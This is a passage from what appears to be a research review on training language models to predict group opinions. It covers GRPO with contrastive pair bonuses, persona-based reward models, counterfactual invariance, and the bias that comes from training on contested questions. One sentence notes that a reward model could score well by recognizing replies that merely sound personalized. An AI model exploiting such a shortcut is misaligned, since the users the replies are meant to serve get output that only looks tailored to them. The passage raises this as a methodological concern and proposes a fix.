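Lin and colleagues tested the method on images, not opinions. They edited a small object in large photographs, such as changing a smartphone in someone's hand into a calculator or a TV remote. A model that guesses from the scene answers "smartphone" every time, much as a model that ignores the respondent repeats the common answer. At full resolution, the model trained with the pair bonus got all three versions right in 63.3% of sets, compared with 58.7% without the bonus and 59.3% with ordinary GRPO. When they calculated the bonus from unrelated questions, the score fell to 57.3%, so the link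 between the versions mattered. At the two lowest resolutions, however, ordinary GRPO did better.

Their text experiment is closer to opinion prediction. The model had to answer from a passage, and in two of the three versions the passage contradicted a fact that the model might remember. Training without the bonus raised the share of sets with all three answers right from 58.6% to 81.0%. Adding the bonus raised it to 81.9%, a gain smaller than the variation between training runs. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on contrasting versions, not from the bonus. OpinionQA already allows such training because it pairs each question with many groups. The bonus helped more with eight versions per set, where it raised the score from 73.4% to 81.4%. Even these results may not carry over to opinions, because a passage settles the answer, whereas a group's name leaves individual answers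 uncertain.

#### Contrasting personas in reward models

*PersonaFeedback* (2025) trains reward models for personalized replies on 10,000 pairs of replies. GPT-4o-mini wrote one reply in each pair with a persona's profile and the other without it, and the reward model learned to prefer the one written with the profile. A reward model could do well on these pairs by recognizing replies that sound personalized, whoever they are for. Using a reply written for a different persona as the rejected one would remove that shortcut.

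Researchers also have an opposite use for pairs that differ only in demographics. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) trains models to behave the same way when the demographic details in a prompt change, and argues that GRPO alone doesn't ensure this. That is the right goal for advice that shouldn't depend on someone's race, for example, but in opinion prediction it would train the model to ignore the viewpoint.

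### Training more often on contested questions

The remaining option is to keep the reward the same and train more often on questions where groups disagree. This doesn't change the best answer for any group on a question in the training data, but on new questions the model may predict disagreement too often.

Suppose two groups' majority answers differ on 20% of yes/no questions, and a model correctly predicts the first group's majority answer to every question. The table shows how often the model's answers match the majority answers across both groups, for three ways of answering for the second group.

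| Answer for the second group | Only contested questions | Half contested | Natural mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first group | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Opposite of the first group | 100% | 75% | 60% |
| The second group's real majority | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the natural mix of questions, ignoring the group lowers the score by only 10 points. Drawing each contested question four times as often makes half the mix contested and increases that loss to 25 points, but always predicting disagreement then scores as well as ignoring the group. If all the questions are contested, always predicting disagreement gets a perfect score.

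Benchmarks already select questions this way. Meister and colleagues drew their 100 OpinionQA questions at random from a set of 500 on which groups often disagree. This makes it easier to see whether a model distinguishes between groups, but the table shows why we can't tell from such a score whether the model does so too often. Researchers who train or test on contested questions should therefore also report results on the natural mix. Ma and colleagues come closer to this by testing on a held-out poll without restricting it to contested questions.

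Selecting questions by difficulty can keep ones on which groups don't differ. Lin and colleagues dropped single images that their starting model got right in at least seven of eight attempts, or in none, because these offer GRPO little to learn from. A survey question that splits both groups 50/50 would pass this filter, since any answer is right about half the time, but knowing the group doesn't help a model answer it.

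Selecting questions by the difference between the groups' recorded answers is better, but small samples make this unreliable too. With 50 respondents in each group, the difference between two shares near 50% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Some of the largest differences will therefore be large only by chance, and a model trained on the same answers will learn them as if they were real. Researchers can avoid this by using half of the respondents to select the questions and the other half to train the model.
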